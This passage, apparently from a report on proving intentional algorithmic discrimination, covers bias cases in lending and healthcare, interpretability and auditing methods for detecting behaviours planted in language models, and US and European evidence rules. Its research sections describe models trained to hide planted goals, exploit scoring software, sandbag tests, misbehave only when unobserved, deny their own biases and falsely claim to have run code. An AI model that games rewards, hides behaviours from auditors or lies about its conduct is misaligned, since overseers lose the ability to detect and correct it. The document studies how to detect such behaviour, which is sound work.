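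The settlement doesn't show whether anybody at Earnest knew of that warning. If somebody did, the company would look less like the lender that never checked for a gap and more like the one that knew and carried on. Massachusetts didn't need to find out, because its consumer protection law forbids unfair practices whatever the motive, and the federal credit rules still contained the effects test in 2025. The failure to test was itself one of the state's complaints, so a company in Earnest's position can't defend itself by saying that it never looked. That is otherwise the easiest defence for an organisation with a masked bias.

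Earnest agreed to write policies for its models and to test them regularly for discriminatory effects, so anyone who later suspects the company of planting a bias can ask for dated test results. To bring the same case about the default rate, a federal regulator relying on the CFPB's current rule would need evidence that someone chose the variable to disadvantage a group. Massachusetts could still bring the case under its own law without that evidence.

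### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-known study of a biased algorithm concerns one that shows every sign of accidental bias. Many US hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

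The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those put forward. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if the software had ranked equally sick patients equally.

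The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked whether the software did what its makers said would have found nothing wrong. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in these data. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how much help Black patients need.

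To test this explanation, the researchers trained three models on the same data and changed only the target.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same thing. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer worked on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

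In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told it to show that the software was not racially biased or stop using it. Optum said the model predicted cost very well, as it was meant to. Neither the researchers nor the regulators had to show that anyone intended the racial gap.

A planted bias is unlikely because predicting cost was normal practice. Other firms and public bodies did the same, insurers have an obvious interest in cost, and billing records make it easy to measure. The outputs alone would also fit a planted bias, since cost would have been a very effective choice for someone who understood health spending and wanted to steer care away from Black patients.

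The manufacturer's cooperation is only weak further evidence of innocence, because a firm with something to hide would also have had good reason to cooperate once a paper in *Science* was on its way. Nobody outside the company has published its early design notes, so any account of its intentions at that stage is still an inference from what was normal in the industry.

### What separated the cases

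None of the four disputes has produced a finding that someone used a model to disadvantage a protected group on purpose. Only Mobley asked a court for one, and he lost that claim before seeing any of Workday's documents. The lack of findings reflects how lawsuits work as much as how common masking is, because lawyers choose the claim they can prove. Wherever the law offered a claim that didn't depend on motive, the claimants or regulators used it.

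The ICE case came closest to proving a purpose, partly by luck, because the software changed on a known date. The agency's own earlier decisions served as the comparison, and its lawyers had to find something else that had changed in the same month. The claimants also knew from the date which emails to ask for. The disputes over Workday, Earnest and the health software had no such date. When a bias is there from a product's first day, there is no earlier unbiased version to compare it with, so investigators have to compare the model with others that someone might have built, as the health researchers did with their three targets. That can show that a better model was possible, but it doesn't trace the bias to a particular person on a particular day.

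The other difference is who had to give up records. ICE is a public body, so a civil liberties group could demand its data and then use the data to start a case. Mobley started with only his own rejections, and most of the records he now needs belong to employers he hasn't sued.

Mobley may still get his evidence. Until he does, the easiest way to tell disguised bias from accidental bias in cases like his would be to find evidence in the model itself.

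## Can interpretability methods find a bias that someone planted?

Interpretability methods examine a model's internals to work out what information it uses and how. They usually need white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's internal numbers and its activity as it runs, which in practice requires a copy of the model from the deployer. An investigator with that copy can often find the part of an application that drove a decision, but finding a bias that somebody has hidden is harder. To measure how much harder, researchers have planted behaviours in models and had other people or AI systems look for them.

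### Five methods and one CV

Suppose an employer uses a language model that reads CVs and answers yes or no to whether each applicant should get an interview. A contractor has fine-tuned the model so that it usually answers no for people who went to a women's college. The employer blames the bias on its old hiring records. An investigator starts with the CV of a well-qualified woman whom the model rejected.

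A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and changes those numbers in layer after layer of calculation. The numbers are its activations. The last layer converts them into a probability for each possible next word, so the investigator can measure how far the model leans towards an interview:

lean = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Attribution scores show how much each part of the CV moved the lean. The simplest way to get them is to delete one line at a time and rerun the model. Gradient methods estimate every word's effect at once by calculating how much the lean would change if the numbers representing that word changed slightly. In this invented case, the line naming the college might score −2.1 and the degree subject +0.8, with everything else near zero. The investigator then knows where to look, whereas a paired test requires a guess about which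 detail matters. The score doesn't show why the line matters, since the model could be penalising small or unfamiliar colleges. Swapping in a mixed college of similar size and reputation would help to identify the reason.

A probe is a small formula that researchers train to read one fact from the activations *h*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The investigator fits the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* on CVs from applicants whose sex is known. If the probe then identifies women accurately on new CVs, the model's activations contain that information. A hiring model with no planted bias would probably give the same result, since CVs are full of clues about sex. In the terms Tschantz used for proxies, a probe shows capacity but not whether the model uses the information.

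Probes also find only what the investigator thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, known as features, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. On any given word, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers or another language model label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. On the rejected CV, the active features might have labels such as "university names" and "organisations for women". The labels are educated guesses, and an active feature may not have affected the decision.

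To test whether it did, the investigator can remove the feature and run the model again:

*h*′ = *h* − *f* × *d*

If removing a feature changes the model's answer from no to yes, and removing other features of similar strength changes nothing, the feature caused the rejection. This comes close to the but-for test in *Bostock*. The investigator can also use steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations, to see whether adding the pattern for "organisations for women" while the model reads a man's CV gets him rejected. Such changes can damage the model and make its answers poor evidence. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model often replied incoherently when they added a pattern stronger than its typical activations.

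Many deployers adapt a general-purpose model, so the fifth method compares the adapted model with the original. Suppose the original rejects 30% of women's-college CVs and 29% of identical CVs naming a mixed college, while the employer's version rejects 85% and 31%. The bias must have entered the model after the original left its developer. Of the five methods, only this one narrows down who could have introduced it.

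### Race, sex and disability inside hiring models

Researchers have begun to look inside models that make hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that 29 language models, tested across 177 occupations, favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The study traces part of this to alignment, the later stage of training that is meant to make a model behave acceptably. Alignment shifted the models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher odds of being hired, and their representation of disability towards lower odds. The study also links this difference to the unequal representation of these groups in the training data.

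An investigator who looked inside one of these models and found a disability pattern pushing it towards rejection might suspect the employer of planting it, even though it came from ordinary training. To learn how many decisions depend on the pattern, the investigator would still have to remove it and count the answers that change.

Sometimes changing the input is enough to remove most of a bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, and all five favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the candidate's name removed nearly all of the effect. An employer could do this without access to the models' internals. It wouldn't help the rejected applicant in the example, whose CV still names her college.

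### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the goal of exploiting errors in the software that scored its answers, and not to admit it. Three of the four teams that looked for the goal found it. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditing team could not identify them with black-box access alone.

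People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They planted each behaviour once with example conversations that showed it and once with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

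The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model in every run, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Another model that wrote many openings for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
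| Another model that prompted the suspect to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Another model that wrote the first words of the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, though an outsider might not be able to use them on a finished hiring product that accepts only CVs. White-box tools, which do use the internals, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

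Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. The agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it could see the active features, several of which concerned AI governance. Two of the black-box tools each led it to the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

None of the 14 behaviours was a bias against a protected group. The closest was a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this bias, but prompting the model to write users' messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. An investigator could similarly have the hiring model make up CVs and check whether women's colleges appear unusually often.

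These results may understate what interpretability can do. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the agent often had useful evidence that it failed to interpret. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may make fuller use of the evidence these tools provide. A human expert with months to prepare for a trial might also do better.

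### Planted biases about race, sex and age

In a test closer to the problem that auditors face, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answered multiple-choice medical questions. One made the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it choose low doses for Asian patients. They trained many versions by different methods and kept the 163 that had clearly learned the bias.

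An AI auditor first saw ten of the model's answers that were affected by the bias, an advantage that a real investigator may not have. It could then question the model, read its reasoning and request output from interpretability tools. Another model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age, largely because the models' written reasoning revealed the race bias more often. Among answers that followed the planted bias, the reasoning relied openly on race 79% of the time, on sex 44% and on age only 9%. The more often a model's reasoning revealed the bias, the better the auditor did with black-box access alone.

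All three interpretability tools improved the results on race. In one model, a tool that translates activations into words showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" next to "minimal" and "smaller" on a question about a dose. The auditor's average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44 because it could tell that the bias was towards underdosing. On age, steering lowered the score by 0.21 on average. With one model, steering produced a reply about lithium, a drug that was not in the question. In one run the auditor spent all its remaining effort on a theory about bipolar disorder, and it did not test the patient's age in any run.

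White-box tools therefore helped most where the bias was already easiest to see. A deployer that wanted to hide discrimination would prefer something like the age bias, which rarely appeared in the model's reasoning. Without white-box tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might have found more.

### Comparing a suspect model with its original

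In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a planted preference slightly changes a model's word probabilities, even on unrelated subjects. The change is too small to notice in ordinary text. To magnify it, they attach a small add-on to the original model and train the add-on to imitate the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 everyday requests. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it learns and exaggerates the most consistent one. An auditor then questions the original model with the add-on attached.

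Researchers planted two harmless preferences in AI models, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta, without leaving anything suspicious in the training text. They chose versions that revealed the preference when asked about animals or drinks but otherwise behaved normally. An AI auditor interviewed each model in separate sessions, knowing that a preference existed but not what it was about.

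| Hidden preference and model | Sessions that found it in the suspect model | Sessions that found it after magnification |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta, Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 100% |
| Owls, Qwen3 4B | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta, Qwen3 4B | 8% | 47% |

The best add-on was about 16 words or word fragments long, and larger ones also began to copy the suspect model's concealment. Copying the suspect model into a full-sized model barely improved detection, and sometimes reduced it. The method still worked after further training on mathematics problems, finding the owls in 28 of 30 sessions.

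The auditor also reported a bias that nobody had planted. In about a quarter of the sessions, it concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, and in about 60% of those it reported nothing else. A quarter is not far below the 33% and 37% for the real preferences before magnification, so an auditor who didn't know the truth could easily have picked the wrong one. Repeating the interview and accepting any finding would make this worse. If each session has a 25% chance of the false conclusion, the chance that at least one of ten independent sessions reaches it is:

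1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Talaei and colleagues count how many sessions reach the same conclusion. This helps rule out one-off errors, but a consistent tendency that the model picked up by accident would also pass this check.

The hiring investigator would need the original model and the output probabilities of both versions, which few outsiders have. The rule about women's colleges is narrow and consistent, much like a brand preference, so the method might find it. Talaei and colleagues expect the method to have more trouble with demographic stereotypes, which may be spread across many small changes, but they haven't tested any.

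Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use further training as the test itself. The auditor trains a copy of the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small, random share of the trainable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it everywhere more quickly than one that doesn't. The score compares the result of limited training with that of full training:

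recovered share = behaviour with limited training / behaviour with full training

Researchers built five pairs of models from Qwen3 8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions said nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. Ten standard attempts to provoke the behaviour did not distinguish the models in a pair. Limited training with 5% of the numbers separated all five pairs. When the researchers removed the control models and compared behaviours instead, the method identified the right behaviour in four of the five models. It failed on laziness, which none of the models learned easily.

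The method also distinguished models with seven of the *AuditBench* behaviours from an untampered model, even though its training examples only resembled the planted behaviour. The researchers had picked those seven partly because the behaviour was already clear, so they are not a fair sample.

In the hiring case, the investigator would write examples in which a model openly rejects women's-college graduates and check whether the employer's model learns this faster than a comparable one. Like a paired test, this requires the investigator to suspect the bias in advance. A positive result wouldn't reveal which applicants trigger the behaviour, because the method doesn't recover the hidden circumstances in which it occurs. Kane and colleagues also state that they have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour. Without those two rates, the investigator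 can't convert a positive result into a probability as in the earlier lender example.

### Asking the model about itself

Asking the hiring model whether it discriminates is simpler, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show in *Did you lie?* why the answer is nearly useless, at least from some models. They put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to an untampered Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective but no when asked whether it had a secret one.

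A tampered version of the model, with a planted goal of exploiting errors in the software that scores a model's answers, was asked the same questions. Eleven of the listed questions concern that goal. The tampered model admitted to it on three of them, and the untampered model, which had no such goal, "admitted" to it on four. The tampered model also answered yes when asked whether it secretly planned to take over the world, which nobody had trained it to do.

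The rate of false confessions varies by model. On questions about four of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the untampered Llama model confessed to things it didn't do between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. An investigator would therefore need to measure the rate on an untampered copy first. All 56 main *AuditBench* models are built on the same Llama model, which may help explain why steering towards honesty did so badly on the benchmark. The steered models often admitted to misconduct that nobody had planted, and the agent followed these false leads.

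A model's denial is not reliable evidence that it is unbiased. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to assume that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, and to deny making that assumption. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, one of these models used feminine forms for the speaker, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Similar training could produce a hiring model that uses applicants' sex and denies it, even if nobody at the employer has lied.

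Cooney and colleagues also tested whether probes could catch such lies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Random guessing scores 0.5. When a model lied because its instructions told it to, the two probes and a related classifier based on its answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models that had learned to lie in training, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had trained the models on examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

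### How much the test models resemble real ones

All these tests use models that researchers altered on purpose, and the results depend heavily on how they altered them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It fell to 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

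Wang and colleagues took 80 existing test models that followed a secret rule when recommending whether to buy a car, and retrained each one from the same starting point to follow the same rule by a different method. The original test models had lost a little of the starting model's general knowledge, and they scored about 14% lower than it did on a test of conversation. Their written reasoning had changed more. An AI judge could tell it from the starting model's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The retrained versions were closer to the starting model. One interpretability tool, which uses each layer of a model to estimate the words it is likely to produce, improved most on the pairs in which retraining had restored the most ability. Testing a tool on damaged models can therefore make it look worse than it is.

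The error can also run in the other direction. Medical models with the race bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while those with the sex bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. Because the direction varies, nobody can apply a simple correction to published success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. A deployer that shaped a hiring model over years by choosing which old decisions to train it on could produce a more diffuse bias.

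Better tools will still have limits, because cryptographers have proved that someone can plant behaviours that no efficient test can detect, a result that Talaei and colleagues mention.

### Planted or learned?

The methods described here detect behaviours whether or not someone planted them. Kane and colleagues also tried theirs on two ordinary open models. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run computer code that it could not have run. Nothing suggests that anyone planted either behaviour, but the method flagged both. With 5% of the numbers trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and zero for two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

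If the employer in the example had trained the model on its own hiring records, and its managers had avoided women's-college graduates for years, the model might have learned the same rule that the contractor planted. The attribution scores, the active feature and the effect of removing that feature could all be the same. In either case, comparing the model with the original would show that the change was made on the employer's side.

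The investigator could distinguish the two by retraining the original model several times on the employer's records, as in the earlier comparison with 200 retrained models, and looking for the women's-college pattern inside each retrained model. If the pattern never appeared, the investigator would ask who else had worked on the model. If it appeared every time, the records would be enough to explain it, unless somebody had doctored them.

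Earlier research, which both Sheshadri and colleagues and Wang and colleagues discuss, found that brief training on one subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that an investigator can sometimes identify the subject from the change. A change that pointed to "women's colleges" and little else would be hard to explain as the result of training on thousands of varied hiring decisions, and would be some of the best evidence of planting that could be found in a model.

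The lack of such a trace proves very little. Wang and colleagues ran this test on their medical models and scored each one from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that nothing about the bias was readable. Every version they had trained only on the bias scored at least 0.989, although they had planted a bias about race, sex or age in each one.

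## Would a court accept interpretability findings as proof?

Suppose the investigator finds a pattern that represents women's colleges inside the hiring model, removes it, and sees most of the rejections change to interviews. To prove intentional discrimination with that result, a US claimant has to establish five facts, each of which depends on the one before.

| Fact to prove | What the model's internals can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
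|---|---|---|
| The examined model made the decision | A copy that reproduces logged scores | Logs, a fingerprint of the file, testimony from staff who ran it |
| It represents the protected characteristic or a proxy | Probes and features | Records of who belongs to the group |
| It relied on this in its decisions | Removing the pattern and rerunning the model | Real applications, the cut-off, any human override |
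| Someone caused the reliance | Comparison with the original and with earlier versions | Training data, version history, retraining experiments |
| That person meant to disadvantage the group | Nothing | Messages, testimony, a false explanation |

It is easy to take the identity of the model for granted, because the deployer hands over a file and says what it is. The expert can check by replaying logged applications through the copy. If all *n* of them give the logged result, then with 95% confidence the copy and the real system disagree on a share of applications no larger than:

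1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 500 applications, that is 0.6%. But two models can make the same decisions for different reasons, so an expert testifying about a model's internals also needs a fingerprint of the model file from when it was in use. The copy must come with the instructions, cut-off and rules used with it.

Removing a pattern and rerunning the model is the strongest evidence interpretability can now offer a court, because it is an experiment on the system that made the decision. The expert should run it on the claimant's own CV and on many others. If the bias works through a proxy, such as the invented lender's shopping habit, the model may contain no pattern for ethnicity. The expert then has to show that the model relies on the habit, and a statistician has to show how closely the habit correlates with ethnicity.

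Comparing the employer's model with the original can show that the change happened on the employer's side. Retraining on the employer's records can show whether those records explain the change, but neither test identifies who was responsible.

No expert can tell from a model's weights whether its bias was deliberate, because a manager who wanted to keep women out can supply the same training examples as one who copied old files without looking. Even if a model trained on company emails recited an incriminating one, investigators would still have to find the original, because language models also invent text. Judges tend to keep experts from giving opinions on motive. In litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin (2004), a federal judge in New York refused to let experts testify about the manufacturer's motives, because jurors could assess those for themselves.

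Suppose a jury thinks it 95% likely that the copy is the deployed model. Assuming the earlier facts are true at each step, it then puts representation at 95%, reliance at 90%, a human cause at 70% and a discriminatory purpose at 60%. Each fact is more likely than not, but the chance that all five are true is 34%. The claimant might still win, because US judges usually ask jurors to decide each element separately, without multiplying. The calculation is still useful for seeing where more evidence would help most. Better proof that the copy is genuine, raising 95% to 99%, would add about one point to the total, while an email that raises purpose from 60% to 90% would add 17.

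### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. Many used to ask only whether the expert's field generally accepted the method. That test, which New York's state courts still use, came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court excluded evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader set of factors to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, its error rate, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive.

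The testimony must also fit the issue. The Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help a jury decide whether a night was dark but not whether a full moon made somebody behave irrationally. A probe that can detect applicants' sex in a model's activations would fail this test if an expert offered it as proof that the model based its decisions on sex.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to help the jury, work from sufficient facts, use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. A judge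 who doubts an interpretability method should therefore not admit testimony based on it merely because the other side can cross-examine the expert.

A result from Wang and colleagues' medical models shows how the factors might apply. The display of words that helped to expose the planted race bias had "Asians" next to "smaller" on a question about a dose. Suppose a claimant's expert got the same display from a hospital's model.

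The method does well on testability, because the researchers had planted the bias and could check the auditor's conclusion. Courts have long admitted some evidence that does worse, such as bite-mark comparison, which the US president's science advisers found in 2016 lacked scientific validity.

The experiment could not measure the false alarm rate, because all 163 models in it had learned a bias. This is a serious weakness, since a judge would want to know how often the same words appear in a model that nobody tampered with.

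The Supreme Court valued peer review and publication mainly because they let other specialists look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues did some of this checking when they showed that badly made test models can make a tool look worse than it is. However, nobody outside the case would have reviewed the expert's reading of the hospital's model, so the opposing expert would have to look for mistakes in it.

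There are hardly any standards for interpretability evidence. Specialists have not agreed on which layers to inspect, how many cases to run, or how prominent a word must be before an expert may rely on it. Ordinary bias testing has a similar problem, since Chien and colleagues list developing legally defensible methods among the obstacles for enforcement agencies.

Acceptance varies by tool. Few specialists would dispute that deleting a line from a CV and rerunning the model shows the effect of that line, but far more would object if an expert presented a list of words displayed by an interpretability tool as the model's reason for a decision.

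Federal courts admit results from software that jurors cannot follow. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court reversed a judge who had excluded STRmix, a program that estimates whether someone's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. One study had tested the program on about 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture, and it wrongly suggested that they had about 1% of the time. The auditing experiments on language models have not produced a comparable error rate for a hiring or lending system.

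A judge in late 2026 would probably exclude the word display if the expert offered it as the only evidence. A removal experiment would have a much better chance of being admitted if paired tests on the same model gave consistent results, but the jury might then find the paired tests convincing on their own.

### Proposed Rule 707

As Furman notes, Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. An expert who used an AI agent to examine the hiring model would have to defend the agent's reliability. The rule does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only ran the tool.

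Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. Unlike the *Frye* and *Daubert* standards, which came from judges, it has to pass through several committees. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment in August 2025, which applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

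Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it.

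The committee did not put the redraft forward. The supervising Standing Committee also decided in June not to act for now, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect until late 2029 or after, based on a May estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

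The committee's draft note is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. It tells them to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability is unproven, though validation studies with a low error rate can be enough to show that it is reliable.

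That guidance would make it hard to offer an AI auditor's conclusions as evidence without an expert. It could also affect a lender that offered its model's written explanation as the true reason for a refusal. A claimant who only proves what the model decided should not have this difficulty, because the refusal is the event in dispute and the claimant is not asking the jury to trust the model.

### Court-appointed experts in Europe

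Civil courts in the EU generally have no jury to protect from weak science. In Germany and France, the judge usually appoints the technical expert, lets the parties object, and decides how much weight to give the report. EU law leaves most rules of evidence to national courts, as long as those rules don't make EU rights practically impossible to enforce.

In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that national judges could find a link from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, but could not presume one automatically. A judge taking the same approach to the hiring model could weigh a removal experiment alongside paired tests and a manager's remarks, without first ruling on whether the experiment's method was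 reliable enough to admit.

A neutral expert suits a field with few specialists, and a deployer may be more willing to open its model to one. But the expert's mistakes may go uncaught. In *Mantovanelli v France* (1997), a court's medical expert questioned hospital staff without the parents of the patient who had died being present. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found the procedure unfair because the parents could comment only after the expert had finished the report. An expert who examined a lender's model in private would create the same problem. US judges may also appoint experts, under Rule 706, but rarely do.

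Evidence about AI in general will not satisfy a court in either system. Grozdanovski discusses a 2020 English case about police facial recognition. The Court of Appeal had scientific evidence that such software can misidentify women and ethnic minority people more often, but nobody had concrete evidence that the software had discriminated in that case. A rejected job applicant who had only studies of hiring bias in other companies' models would be in a similar position. Grozdanovski also distinguishes the logic behind a system's output from a person's reasons for relying on that output, and interpretability can help explain only the logic.

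### What a usable report would contain

An expert who examines a model without a fixed question will nearly always find something that looks like evidence. If a sparse autoencoder has 16,000 features and none of them affects rejection, about 800 will still appear to at the usual 5% error rate. Before receiving the model, the expert should therefore write down which group and decision they will test and what size of effect would count, and give that document to the court or the other side. The expert can still explore half of the applications if they keep the other half to confirm any findings.

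To measure an expert's error rates, a neutral party could take models of the same type as the deployed one and plant a bias in some of them, without telling the expert which ones. By the same formula used for replaying applications, if the expert raises no false alarms on 60 clean models, the true false-alarm rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. No false alarms on 300 clean models would put it below 1%.

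Training that many versions of a large model may be too expensive. In a cheaper check, similar to an identity parade, the neutral party mixes the deployed model with 19 honestly retrained ones, and the expert must identify the one with the bias without knowing which the employer used. A random guess would be right one time in 20. A correct answer would show that the deployed model stands out, though an engineering mistake could also make it stand out.

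The opposing expert must be able to repeat the work on the same copy of the model. Federal procedure already requires experts to disclose the facts and data they considered, and for interpretability that should include the code, the random settings and the tests that found nothing. The opposing expert should also train a separate autoencoder, since two autoencoders trained on the same model can divide its activations into different features. If the rejections disappear only when the experts use the claimant's autoencoder, the judge has good reason to doubt the finding.

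Finally, the report should state in ordinary language what the expert has not shown. For the hiring model, the expert might write that the copy reproduced all 500 logged decisions, that removing the women's-college pattern reversed 212 of 250 rejections, and that removing other patterns of equal strength reversed no more than four. In the next sentence, the expert should write that these tests do not reveal who introduced the pattern or whether anyone noticed or wanted it.

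### Dating a change

An investigator who has several versions of a model can find out when a bias appeared. In the ICE case, a known date led the claimants' lawyers to the email that explained the change. With a private company's model, the investigator may have to work out the date.

Suppose the employer kept 64 weekly versions of its hiring model. The investigator runs the same 1,000 pairs of CVs through the first and last versions, with the two CVs in each pair identical except for the college. The gap in rejection rates is 2 percentage points in the first version and 54 in the last. Testing the middle version shows which half of the period contains the jump, and six such tests, each halving the remaining period, identify the week. This works only if the bias arrived in one step and stayed.

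Outputs alone are enough to trace the change to the week that produced version 41. The model's internals can help explain what happened that week. If the women's-college pattern began pushing towards rejection in version 41 and little else changed, the cause was probably narrow. If hundreds of patterns shifted together, the employer may simply have moved to a newer general-purpose model or added a large batch of records.

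The version history should show who made the change and what else went in that week. The investigator can rebuild version 41 several times, leaving out a different change each time. Suppose the gap disappears when a file of 900 example decisions is left out. Somebody created that file and somebody approved it, and there may be messages about it from that week. If a coding agent added the file, the investigator needs the agent's instructions and the name of whoever wrote them.

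Comparing versions of a system can connect a bias to a decision and a person, but that person may say the bias came from a file that another department supplied and nobody checked. The comparison also fails if the bias built up through many small updates, or if the deployer kept only the latest version.

### Enough to justify discovery?

Interpretability findings that are too weak to win at trial may still be enough to get a plaintiff access to a deployer's files. US judges do not apply Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, when they decide whether a complaint is plausible. In discovery, a party can then demand relevant material even if it would be inadmissible at trial.

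A modest interpretability finding can justify a narrow demand for documents. If the chance of deliberate bias was 10% before the expert's finding, and the finding is three times as likely when the bias is deliberate, the chance rises to 25%. That is too low to win at trial, but it is a good reason to demand a few weeks of messages about version 41.

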